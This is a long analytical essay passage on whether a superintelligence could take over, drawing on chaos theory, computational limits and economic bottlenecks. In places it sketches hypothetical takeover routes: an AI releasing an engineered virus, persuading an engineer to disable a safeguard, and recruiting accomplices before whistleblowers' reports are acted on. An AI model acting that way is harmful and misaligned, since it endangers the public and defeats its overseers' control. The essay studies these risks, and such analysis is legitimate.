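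The hardest step to assess concerns technology that nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines showing people in the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. They would understand a plan to cool a house by running river water over its surfaces, but they would not see why the sketch should work, because they don't know the physics behind it. In the same way, people who prepare against hacking, bombs and known diseases might not recognise the technology that defeats them.

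In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence releasing a virus that spreads easily and seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, and humanity then turns to the AI for cures (described in the magazine *The Argument*, in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*). They don't present this as a forecast. They also expect much more advanced machinery, and in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* they cite living organisms as a guide to what engineering at that scale can do. They think physical tests would not slow a superintelligence down much.

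*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* disputes this. Most of what an AI would need to learn about tiny machines is specific to them, so it could not learn it from unrelated experiments or easily hide the work inside them. Its operators could probably delay it by years if they wanted to and the rest of the world cooperated a little. The two sides disagree about how long the AI would take, and Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody has tried to estimate this. An estimate isn't possible for inventions that nobody can name.

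### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky thinks we can know who would win without any of these details. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he says he is too weak at chess to predict different moves for Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, but he would still expect Kasparov to win. Likewise, a visitor to an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can predict that the friend will get there.

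Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the point more precisely, using IBM's chess program Deep Blue. Before each move, a human opponent assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. A second program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random according to those probabilities. The human's forecast of the next move is identical for both programs, but the human should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. This is because an odd move by Deep Blue is probably a strong move for reasons the human missed, while an odd move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

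So we can predict a result without predicting the steps. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay found this unremarkable, because we can do the same with a thermostat. We don't know when the heating will come on tonight, but we know the room will be at 20 degrees. The reader added that we are confident Kasparov will win because he has a record of beating other masters. Such predictions also depend on circumstances. The thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees only if the boiler is powerful enough for the weather, and the friend reaches the airport only if some road is open. Kasparov wins because skill decides chess games that start from equal positions.

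Yudkowsky thinks real contests are hardly ever like noughts and crosses, where extra skill very soon stops helping. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a chess game without playing better chess, such as drugging the opponent, bribing the referee or switching the pieces when nobody is looking. *Rich domain* defines a domain as "rich" if it has too many strategies for us to search and we can't easily prove that a given outcome is out of reach.

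This is a good reason not to feel safe, but not enough reason to expect defeat. There may be no winning strategy, even though we can't rule one out. Humans can also act outside the rules of the game, for example by cutting off the electricity of an AI that could bribe the referee.

A more skilled player can also lose by starting too far behind. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that an average chess player will beat a superintelligence that has only a king and pawns. In the strategy game StarCraft, he thinks delaying the superintelligence by 30 seconds at the start would probably be enough for great human players to beat it consistently. He compares a lone AI facing humanity to a StarCraft player with a single drone on a map covered in enemy bases. He also asks how an AI could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. Chaos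 theory does put firm limits on some predictions, as the research group AI Impacts points out. One of Hoel's readers answered that nobody needs a forecast for a plan that works in any weather.

Hoel is surely right that the position with only a king and pawns is hopeless, but it is hard to tell which positions are hopeless before anyone has played them. When its handicap bots passed a million games in December 2025, the Leela Chess Zero team recalled that two years earlier nobody would have imagined the bots easily beating grandmasters after starting without a rook.

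Leela Chess Zero reported that players in the March 2026 contest found it fairly easy to draw against the bots, because a bot that was still far behind would usually let them repeat moves. A draw didn't help players win the prize, but people facing a hostile AI might be quite happy with one, if keeping what they have counts as a draw.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Besides chess, defenders' one large example of intelligence winning from a weak position is the human species. Yudkowsky imagines an observer five million years ago, when predators had claws, prey had shells or poison, and no species had ever dominated all the others. Early humans, whom he calls "Squishy Things", had no armour and fingers too weak to break a tree. The observer would have said that they could never cut stone, because that takes steel and their bodies don't produce any. Humans now make steel and nuclear weapons and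 have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees, which have fairly similar bodies but smaller brains, live only where humans let them.

David Chapman, in *Better without AI*, replies that the timing is wrong. For hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and he attributes them to cultural evolution. People did not become innately smarter at the start of the Industrial Revolution either. So the great increases in human power did not come from an increase in the intelligence of individual brains.

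Chapman overstates how weak early humans were. Long before farming, they had fire and spears and had spread as far as Australia, while chimpanzees remained in Africa. But he is right that people with brains much like ours achieved very little by modern standards for most of their history, which weakens any simple inference from a better brain to a better weapon.

Defenders can answer that chimpanzees had the same hundreds of thousands of years and accumulated almost nothing. A commenter on *Against intelligence* similarly argued that anyone who doubts intelligence is useful needs another explanation for the success of *Homo sapiens*. Culture is the obvious candidate, but learning, keeping and adding to a culture takes a certain kind of brain. On this view, intelligence was necessary for human dominance, and humans took so long because they had to build everything from nothing. An AI would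 skip that delay because, as Alexander observes, it would start with all of human civilisation and technology around it.

That reply preserves the claim that intelligence matters, but it weakens the comparison. Humans did not have to take over a civilisation that chimpanzees were guarding. Chimpanzees had no libraries, factories or armies, and they could not discuss what humans were doing. Nor did they build the first humans, whereas people would build an AI and could control its power supply. An AI would gain from human culture, but its opponents would have the same culture and a head start in using it. The chimpanzee case shows how much a more intelligent species can eventually gain, but it tells us much less about who would win in the first few years.

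### Can anyone test the claim?

A defender can answer any proposed safeguard by saying that a superintelligence would find a way around it. Critics object that this reply fits every case equally well. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who credit an AI with an "intelligence advantage" think they have explained something but can make no new predictions. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book on similar grounds. Given its title, they expected the book to be full of evidence, but found that it wasn't. The three are not neutral, since they begin by saying that critics accuse them of doing work that is about to destroy the world.

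Yudkowsky answers that a belief in someone's skill does rule out some outcomes. If Kasparov loses, for example, the belief in his skill was wrong. Other defenders say that a forecast can only be tested against a rival forecast. People who predicted general-purpose AI agents risked being wrong when others said such agents were impossible. But optimists and pessimists who both expect such agents will predict the same events for years, so neither group has the better record so far. Critics reply that a theory should rule out some outcomes regardless of what its rivals predict. MIRI itself has called the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI "a huge problem".

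The charge seems fair when "it would find a way" is the whole argument. Betting blindly on Kasparov was reasonable only after he had beaten many grandmasters, and no AI has a record of beating humanity. The answer is sometimes true, but we need to know when. The claims behind it, however, can be tested. If thought can replace experiments, AI-run laboratories should need fewer and fewer experiments for each discovery. If intelligence can obtain missing inputs, better models should earn more when they start with no money and no friends. If successive models got much better at mathematics but no better at either of these, that would count heavily against the unbounded view.

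Defenders could commit to such results in advance. In the parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a chess player called Mr. Humman argues that the most important lessons come first, so a stronger player can't be much better than he is. A young woman asks whether he would bet a lot of money on a game, and he declines. The same offer would also test someone who is certain that a superintelligence would win, provided they had to name the starting position and time limit before betting.

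## Limits on prediction and computation

However intelligent an AI became, it could not pick the winning numbers of a fair lottery more often than anyone else. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, say that such tasks have a "low ceiling". Noughts and crosses also leaves no room to outperform humans, but that is because people can already play it perfectly. The limits on an AI's power therefore depend partly on whether the tasks that bring power are more like lotteries or more like chess, where machines can outperform people.

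In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and where everything was at one instant. If it could also analyse all this, it would know the future as surely as the past. In a world like that, a more intelligent AI could keep making better predictions and use them to excel at anything. Heninger and Johnson answer that Laplace's intelligence has to know the present exactly. For many systems, approximate knowledge of the present allows even approximate predictions only for a short time.

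### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Scientists call such systems chaotic. If we measure the state of a chaotic system with a small error δ, the error grows exponentially, and after a time *t* it can be as large as δe^(λ*t*), as Cook (2022) explains in *Lyapunov exponents*. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate of growth. Let Δ be the largest error we can tolerate before the forecast becomes useless. Setting δe^(λ*T*) equal to Δ and solving for *T* gives the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead we can usefully predict:

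*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Instruments a thousand times more precise would divide the initial error δ by 1,000, which would add ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the prediction horizon. Errors double every ln(2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ, so the new instruments would extend the horizon by only about ten doubling times. Another thousandfold improvement would add ten more.

More precise measurement extends predictions of a pinball game only slightly. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's round disks, so an error the size of an atom grows as large as a disk in 12 bounces. Instruments a thousand times more precise would add only about four bounces, and quantum physics limits how precise any instrument could be.

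Weather is harder still to predict, because its errors don't all grow at the same rate. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Palmer (2024) writes that errors in the position and strength of a large storm system double about every three days. If those were the only errors, measuring the storm a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by about a month. But errors in individual clouds double faster, errors in the eddies around them faster still, and both eventually affect the whole storm.

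Palmer gives the example of a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts storms well for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes removes some errors, but the smaller errors that remain grow twice as fast, so the forecast stays good for only three and a half days longer. Halving the width again adds less than two days. Even halving it forever would extend the forecast to only 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days.

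The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969 that some fluids have a fixed horizon like this, which reducing the initial error cannot extend unless the error is exactly zero. When Palmer wrote, nobody knew whether this was true of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids. In September 2026 an OpenAI system settled a related question by proving that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where its speed becomes infinite (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). But ordinary weather could have a longer horizon even if some flows break down like this. The two-week limit is therefore still a conjecture, though the behaviour of physics-based weather models supports it.

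AI has made forecasts better and greatly reduced the computation they take, but mostly within that limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models now beat the best physics-based ones on a wide range of common measures. The AI models learn from about 40 years of weather records, although an earlier estimate had put the amount needed to forecast from data alone at around 10^30 years. That estimate is a good reason to be wary of claims that a task is impossible. Still, the model that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on real weather was useful for only 9.1 days. This is close to Heninger and Johnson's figure of about ten days, after which they say simulations do worse than historical averages.

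The AI models seem to do well because their training data leave out the smallest and fastest movements of air. The models can still learn how those movements affect large weather patterns, but without picking up their rapidly growing errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on Pangu-Weather, an AI system with separate versions for different time steps. The version that moves forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one that moves an hour at a time, and so has to follow faster changes, did so for only two.

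The omission also has drawbacks. Tobias Selz and George Craig, whose experiment Palmer describes, ran pairs of forecasts with starting conditions a thousand times closer together than usual. The tiny differences grew very fast in a physics-based model, as they should, but not in an AI model. AI models also struggle to forecast extreme weather that has no precedent in their records. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) puts the limit of prediction much further out than two weeks. But a model in which small errors grow too slowly could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

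### Is there always a shortcut?

Chaotic systems are hard to forecast without exact knowledge of their current state. Some processes might be hard to forecast even with that knowledge. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can learn its outcome faster than by going through all its steps.

Dean Ball's essay *2023* (2026) describes a hypothetical dry, mountainous planet that will soon gain an atmosphere, rain and seasons. Somebody shows a superintelligence a map of the planet and asks exactly where every river, lake and ocean will be in 50 years. Ball thinks no computation could reach the answer faster than the water takes to shape the planet, so even a superintelligence would have to wait the 50 years.

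Ball asserts this without proving it. Theorists have proved that some computations can't be shortened much, but nobody has shown that lake formation is one of them. A rough answer would also be much easier than an exact one. Water collects in basins, which an ordinary computer can find on a map. A superintelligence could probably mark many of the large lakes immediately, though it would probably get their shorelines wrong, because those depend on decades of rain and erosion. Ball anticipates this objection and specifies that a general idea of where the water might end up doesn't count, but that would be enough for most purposes, such as deciding where to build a house. AI weather models also forecast better by ignoring much of what the air is doing.

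Ball argues more broadly that people cannot work out most of the interesting things about the universe from first principles. He imagines Aristotle raising a baby in ancient Greece who will grow up to have an IQ of 1,000, and strongly doubts that the child would invent all of modern science within a few decades. Better theories usually come from trying things out, which takes time and money.

Much of what people have already learned is also hard to obtain. Ball gives the example of the chipmaker TSMC. Taiwanese law forbids making some of the company's knowledge public, and some of the rest exists only in how its employees work together, so no single employee could reveal it. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known version of this argument, that knowledge is scattered unevenly among people and no one can gather it all. Together with several other obstacles, this leads Ball to doubt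 that an AI could take over the world.

The example of the baby is a good argument against expecting a superintelligence to deduce physics from a falling apple. It is less relevant to the AI that companies are building, which starts with a large share of everything people have written since Aristotle. TSMC's knowledge is a more serious obstacle, but its employees acquired that knowledge by making chips. An AI in charge of chip factories could presumably learn in the same way, though only as fast as the factories ran.

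### Limits that come with a proof

Mathematics is the subject where reasoning from first principles achieves the most, and also the one where people can sometimes prove limits on how well any mind could ever do. Two results from 2026 are good examples.

Computers multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, when they draw graphics or train AI. The textbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer contains *n*² numbers, but no one had ruled out getting arbitrarily close to 2.

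In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication could be as low as 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it published another AI-generated proof that the exponent could go no lower. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the second proof starts with networks that check a list for repeated entries. If somebody could multiply matrices with a lower exponent, they could also compress many of these networks into one. The compressed network would be smaller than any network that can do the job, which is a contradiction.

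The theorem also shows that any general method for multiplying two grids with *n* numbers on each side needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions if it uses ordinary arithmetic, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). When *n* is 10,000, the textbook method takes a trillion multiplications, and no such method can take fewer than 500 million multiplications or divisions, however intelligent its designer is.

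This is a rare task for which we know how much improvement was possible. If we ignore constant factors, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 cuts the work on grids of that size to about a third. AI found an improvement that people had failed to find for decades, and within two months it had proved that the exponent could not go any lower. But constant factors matter in practice, and the new method has not made real computers faster.

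Such proofs are very hard to find. The same paper also shows that the number of logical steps needed to check a list for repeats grows faster than the length of the list, though outside researchers noticed this result only later. Infobae reports that experts had sought such a result without success since the early 1970s. For most tasks, then, the lack of a proven limit is little evidence that no limit exists.

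The other result is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns networks of points that each need a colour. For every link between two points, a rule says that each choice of colour at one end allows only one colour at the other. In some networks we can satisfy almost all the rules at once, and in others hardly any. The conjecture was that telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

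This affects more familiar problems, such as dividing guests between two rooms to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number for any guest list. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even 88 per cent is NP-hard. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the proof in a large set of results that OpenAI released in October after having a model attempt about 4,000 problems.

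Unlike the matrix theorem, this theorem rules out a fast method only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. Most researchers suspect that P ≠ NP, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), but nobody has proved it.

Researchers have been wrong about the limits of computation before. Many of them believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The goal is to make each variable true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables, is satisfied. The hypothesis was that even the best method takes work that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers relied on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026).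 In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic separately disproved it. A superintelligence couldn't get around a proven limit, but it might well discover that some limits everyone had assumed don't exist.

Even real limits may rarely constrain an agent. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no fast method solves every case, but the cases that come up in practice may still be easy. Airlines schedule their crews every day, although the general problem is NP-hard. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers are studying how often hard problems are actually hard.

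A limit on computation that applies equally to both sides of a contest doesn't protect the weaker side. Theorists have proved that the time needed for perfect play in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. The engine Leela still beats grandmasters in fast games after giving up a rook, because it only has to play better than they do.

Computational hardness protects people better when they can choose the problem an attacker must solve. Cryptographers, for example, try to build codes on problems that are hard in nearly every case, so that an attacker can't wait for an easy one. For most codes in use, they have good reasons to think the problem is hard but no proof.

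### When people respond to the forecast

Unlike storms, people often change course in response to a forecast, which social scientists call reflexivity. Suppose a traffic app announces what percentage of drivers will take a certain bridge. If it announced zero, 80 per cent would take the bridge, expecting an empty road. Each extra percentage point in the announcement puts off 0.6 per cent of all drivers, so announcing *x* leads to 80 − 0.6*x* per cent on the bridge. If the app announced 80, only 32 per cent would take the bridge, and the only announcement that would prove correct is 50.

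A public forecast can sometimes be accurate even when people react to it, but the forecaster has to know how they will react. In other cases, no public forecast can be correct. For example, if a footballer is determined to shoot wherever the goalkeeper says the ball won't go, any prediction the goalkeeper announces will be wrong.

An AI could avoid this by keeping its predictions to itself, at least until it acted on them. If it bought shares it expected to rise, its purchases would push up the price and alert other traders. This would be a bigger problem for an AI trying to invest billions of dollars than for one trying to earn its first thousand.

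People can also deliberately make themselves unpredictable. A LessWrong commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests basing decisions on random numbers that the AI cannot influence. Somebody who plays rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die will win a third of the rounds on average, even against a superintelligence. A guard who chooses patrol times at random gets similar protection, though a burglar could still bribe the guard.

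### Steering without predicting

Several of Heninger and Johnson's readers replied, much as one of Hoel's did, that an AI could choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what an AI could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity and taking over.

Heninger argues that a player's skill has a ceiling because nobody can plan around a ball they can't predict, and that players improve by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the calculation of 12 bounces describes a table with no player, so it can't be used to judge how well anyone could play. This objection seems right about pinball, because an expert keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it and then needs to predict only the next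 second or so.

Keeping a system within bounds in this way is called feedback control. The agent watches the system and keeps correcting it. If each correction leaves an error δ, and the largest error the agent can allow is Δ, the horizon formula gives the time *T* it has before it must correct again.

A child can keep a broom upright on an open palm, even though nobody can predict which way it would fall if left balanced on its end. A broom isn't chaotic, but small errors in its position at first grow exponentially, as they do in a chaotic system. Suppose the top starts a millimetre off centre, the error doubles every fifth of a second, and the child can recover as long as it stays below ten centimetres. That hundredfold growth takes between six and seven doublings, so the child has about 1.3 seconds to move. Eyesight a thousand times sharper would add only two seconds, which the child doesn't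 need to keep the broom upright.

According to AI Impacts, the controller of a chaotic system must be able to push on it in the same way as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and must do so faster than the errors grow. If it can, chaos helps, because small pushes have large effects. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that with precise enough knowledge, an agent with very little influence could steer such a system far into the future. Others replied that the agent would have to keep intervening, and that a less intelligent opponent with faster reactions could undo its work.

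An AI could probably meet both conditions in a factory it ran. Steering the weather across a continent would be much harder. Errors grow fastest in the smallest eddies, so the AI would need instruments and some way of pushing the air almost everywhere.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, and suggest that this might make people harder to manipulate. One reader replied that many people are already good at manipulating others without being superintelligent. A good salesperson doesn't need to know what a customer will say next, because they can listen and adjust.

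Suppose an AI needs a particular engineer to disable a safeguard on a particular night. It can't script the whole conversation in advance, so it has to stay in touch and notice doubts in time to answer them. If it loses contact, the engineer may have second thoughts. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the persuasive effect faded within months, though forgetting may explain this better than chaos does. A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that if an AI had to keep intervening to maintain its influence, a nature retreat would be enough to free someone from it.

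Suppose instead that any accomplice would do, and the AI approached 1,000 people, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of agreeing. It could expect about 20 accomplices, although it couldn't predict who they would be. The chance that nobody agreed would be 0.98^1000, or about two in a billion.

But the same arithmetic applies to people who might raise the alarm. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody reported it would be 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. The AI could expect about ten reports, so its 20 accomplices would have to finish their work before anyone acted on a report.

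## Time, data and capital as limits on what intelligence achieves

An AI and any accomplices it recruited would still need resources, since most projects take equipment, materials and time as well as thought. When one ingredient runs short, adding more of another may achieve very little. For example, an air force with ten planes and a hundred pilots gains almost nothing by hiring another pilot.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks what the marginal returns to intelligence would be if intelligence became very plentiful. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He doubts they would transform the world within days, but also rejects the view that they would add very little.

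He lists five factors that would hold them back. Processes in the outside world take time, however fast an AI thinks. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose constraints through laws, habits and politics, which have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Finally, the laws of physics set absolute limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

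A law-abiding AI would have to accept the constraints people impose. Amodei treats an AI that ignored the law as a separate problem. Such an AI would face these constraints only where somebody enforced them.

Amodei expects other factors to constrain intelligence heavily at first, but he thinks AI will gradually work around most of them, although physical laws will remain. An AI that at first had to wait for animal experiments might later develop a way to learn the same things from cells in a dish. It might also help physicists build a bigger accelerator, or help governments improve clinical trials. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI too, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because the other factors will still limit what the better AI can do.

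Amodei's main evidence comes from biology, where he thinks that having many more talented researchers could make major discoveries at least ten times as frequent. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries also seem to come later than they could have. For example, bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and Amodei writes that people knew of this in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes.

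That example is weaker than it looks. Researchers noticed the odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, but no experiment showed that they helped bacteria resist viruses until 2007. Gene editing followed within about six years. A cleverer scientist might have saved some of the 25 years, but researchers spent much of that time collecting the data that made the idea possible.

### A formula for the disagreement

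Let *I* stand for intelligence and *K* for everything else a project needs, such as machines, energy, data and permission. Economists often describe how two ingredients combine to produce an output *Y* with this formula:

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight *K* gets. The number ρ, which is below 1, sets how easily one ingredient can replace the other. Suppose *a* is 1/2 and *K* stays at 1. The formula then simplifies to *Y* = 2*I*/(*I* + 1) if ρ is −1, and to *Y* = (1 + √*I*)²/4 if ρ is 1/2.

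| Intelligence (*I*) | Output if ρ = −1 | Output if ρ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1.9998 | 2,550 |

When ρ is −1, output never passes 2, however large *I* grows. Similarly, better recipes won't let a restaurant with one oven cook more meals than the oven holds. When ρ is 1/2, output grows without limit even though *K* never changes, because thought can replace missing equipment. For example, engineers who can simulate a car crash need to wreck fewer cars. Disagreements about how much a superintelligence could achieve are largely about which column of the table is closer to the truth, and for how long.

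In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) apply this formula to a whole economy, with physical production in place of *K*. They argue that ρ is negative, so the benefits of more intelligence level off. At their peak, computers and the internet added at most about one percentage point to annual economic growth, although the price of computing was halving roughly every two years. In a Danish study they cite, workers who used chatbots saved only about 3 per cent of their time.

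This evidence fits a negative ρ, but it has other explanations. The Danish workers had early chatbots that couldn't carry out long tasks, and firms may need many years to reorganise around a new technology. Kording and Marinescu don't measure ρ directly either. They borrow a figure for a different quantity, how easily manufacturers can replace workers with machines.

ρ may also change over time. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology might turn physical tasks into virtual ones, as video calls have done with some business trips, which would make intelligence a better substitute for other inputs. Amodei's view could be put in the same terms, with a ρ that starts negative and rises over the years.

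### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models the economy as a long list of essential tasks, so output depends heavily on the least productive ones. It builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that when one industry becomes very productive, its products get cheap and people spend a growing share of their money on everything else. For example, farms now need very few workers, but a haircut takes about as long as it ever did. Growth may therefore depend less on what we do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. In one version of the model, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks shrinks towards zero.

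Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate this limit for the United States. Their main assumption corresponds to a ρ of about −2.3. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the economy, and if AI became infinitely good at everything software now does, output would rise by 2 per cent at most. If AI became infinitely good at all the cognitive work people do, which they estimate is a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18 per cent.

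That second figure depends heavily on ρ. Output would rise by 50 per cent if ρ were −1, and would more than triple if it were −1/3. The calculation also holds everything else fixed, so it assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work stay idle. Many would presumably move to tasks that still needed people, which would raise output further.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, incomes in 2060 will be 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060. Incomes can't become infinite in reality, and even in the simulation this happens only if machines take over every essential task. The historical part of the work is rougher than these figures suggest,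 because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated each year, a measurement they themselves call heroic.

The last few tasks matter just as much in research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, considers a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines, with ρ again at −1. If the machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over a quarter of the tasks people do, it would go 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90 per cent, 225 times. By the same formula, 95 per cent would make it 900 times as fast. These figures assume that AI improves every machine in the laboratory. If it improved only half of them and left the microscopes and centrifuges as they were, the speed-up from better machines alone would fall from 2.25 times to 1.44.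 Jones therefore expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and perhaps only modest ones in drug development.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. The timing of automation also matters. The blogger Bayesian Investor, replying to Jones and Tonetti in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than they assume.

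Charles Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing the risks forward, since breaking one link can be enough to break a chain. For example, a bank needs thousands of things to go right every day, so somebody who wants to stop it from working may need to make only one of them go wrong.

### Los Alamos and the factories

The Manhattan Project shows how much brilliant people can depend on factories. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $1.9 billion. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the bombs, accounted for about $74 million, or 4 per cent. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the enriched uranium and the plutonium, cost nearly $1.6 billion, or more than 80 per cent. Even infinitely clever physicists at Los Alamos would have had to wait for the plants to produce this material.

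But more intelligence could have helped more than the budget suggests, because much of the spending at the plants compensated for missing knowledge. Engineers at Oak Ridge built plants for three ways of enriching uranium, partly because they couldn't tell which would work best. The project had also tried spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, but gave up after repeated breakdowns. Engineers later got centrifuges to work well enough to enrich uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity needed for gaseous diffusion, one of the Oak Ridge methods.

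Better knowledge eventually removed the need for most of a very large power supply, but this took until the late 1950s, and engineers got there by building machines and watching them fail. A superintelligence might have needed fewer failures, but nobody knows how many fewer. *K* was close to a hard limit over the three years of the wartime project, but much less of one over fifteen years.

### Slow adoption and unwritten knowledge

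*K* also includes people's willingness to use a new technology. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and deciding to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital can't use a diagnostic method until somebody turns it into a product, and even then its managers may take years to decide they trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades.

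Their November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani focuses more on what people could do about such delays. Kapoor and colleagues call bottlenecks the starting point of analysis, and they criticise people who point out that clinical trials take years and go no further. They would ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, or whether regulators could work differently. They also think some resistance is harmful, such as opposition to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

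Narayanan and Kapoor cite Amodei's prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years as an example of a view that often ignores practical obstacles. This seems a little unfair, since his framework is largely a list of obstacles. They and Amodei disagree mainly about speed. He thinks much of the change could come within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, while they expect people and organisations to move far more slowly.

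Slow adoption limits how fast AI can change a whole economy, but it is a weaker limit on how powerful one AI could become. An AI might become powerful if one large company or army adopted it early, even if many schools and hospitals did not.

Some of the knowledge an AI would need exists only in how people work together, as Dean Ball argued about the chipmaker TSMC. Transferring this kind of knowledge is slow even for the company that has it. In 2023, TSMC announced that production at its first Arizona factory would start late because it had too few skilled workers to install the equipment, and that it would send experienced technicians from Taiwan.

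An AI could learn what those technicians knew by working alongside them, and only one copy would have to learn each trick, but someone would first have to let the AI into the factory.

### Which research tasks AI can finish alone

AI research should be one of the easiest kinds of research for AI to speed up, because nearly all of it happens on computers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents finished without help 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

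The results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that delivers a finished model to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, they also completed 69 per cent of communication tasks, 58 per cent of analysis tasks and 43 per cent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. They still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct.

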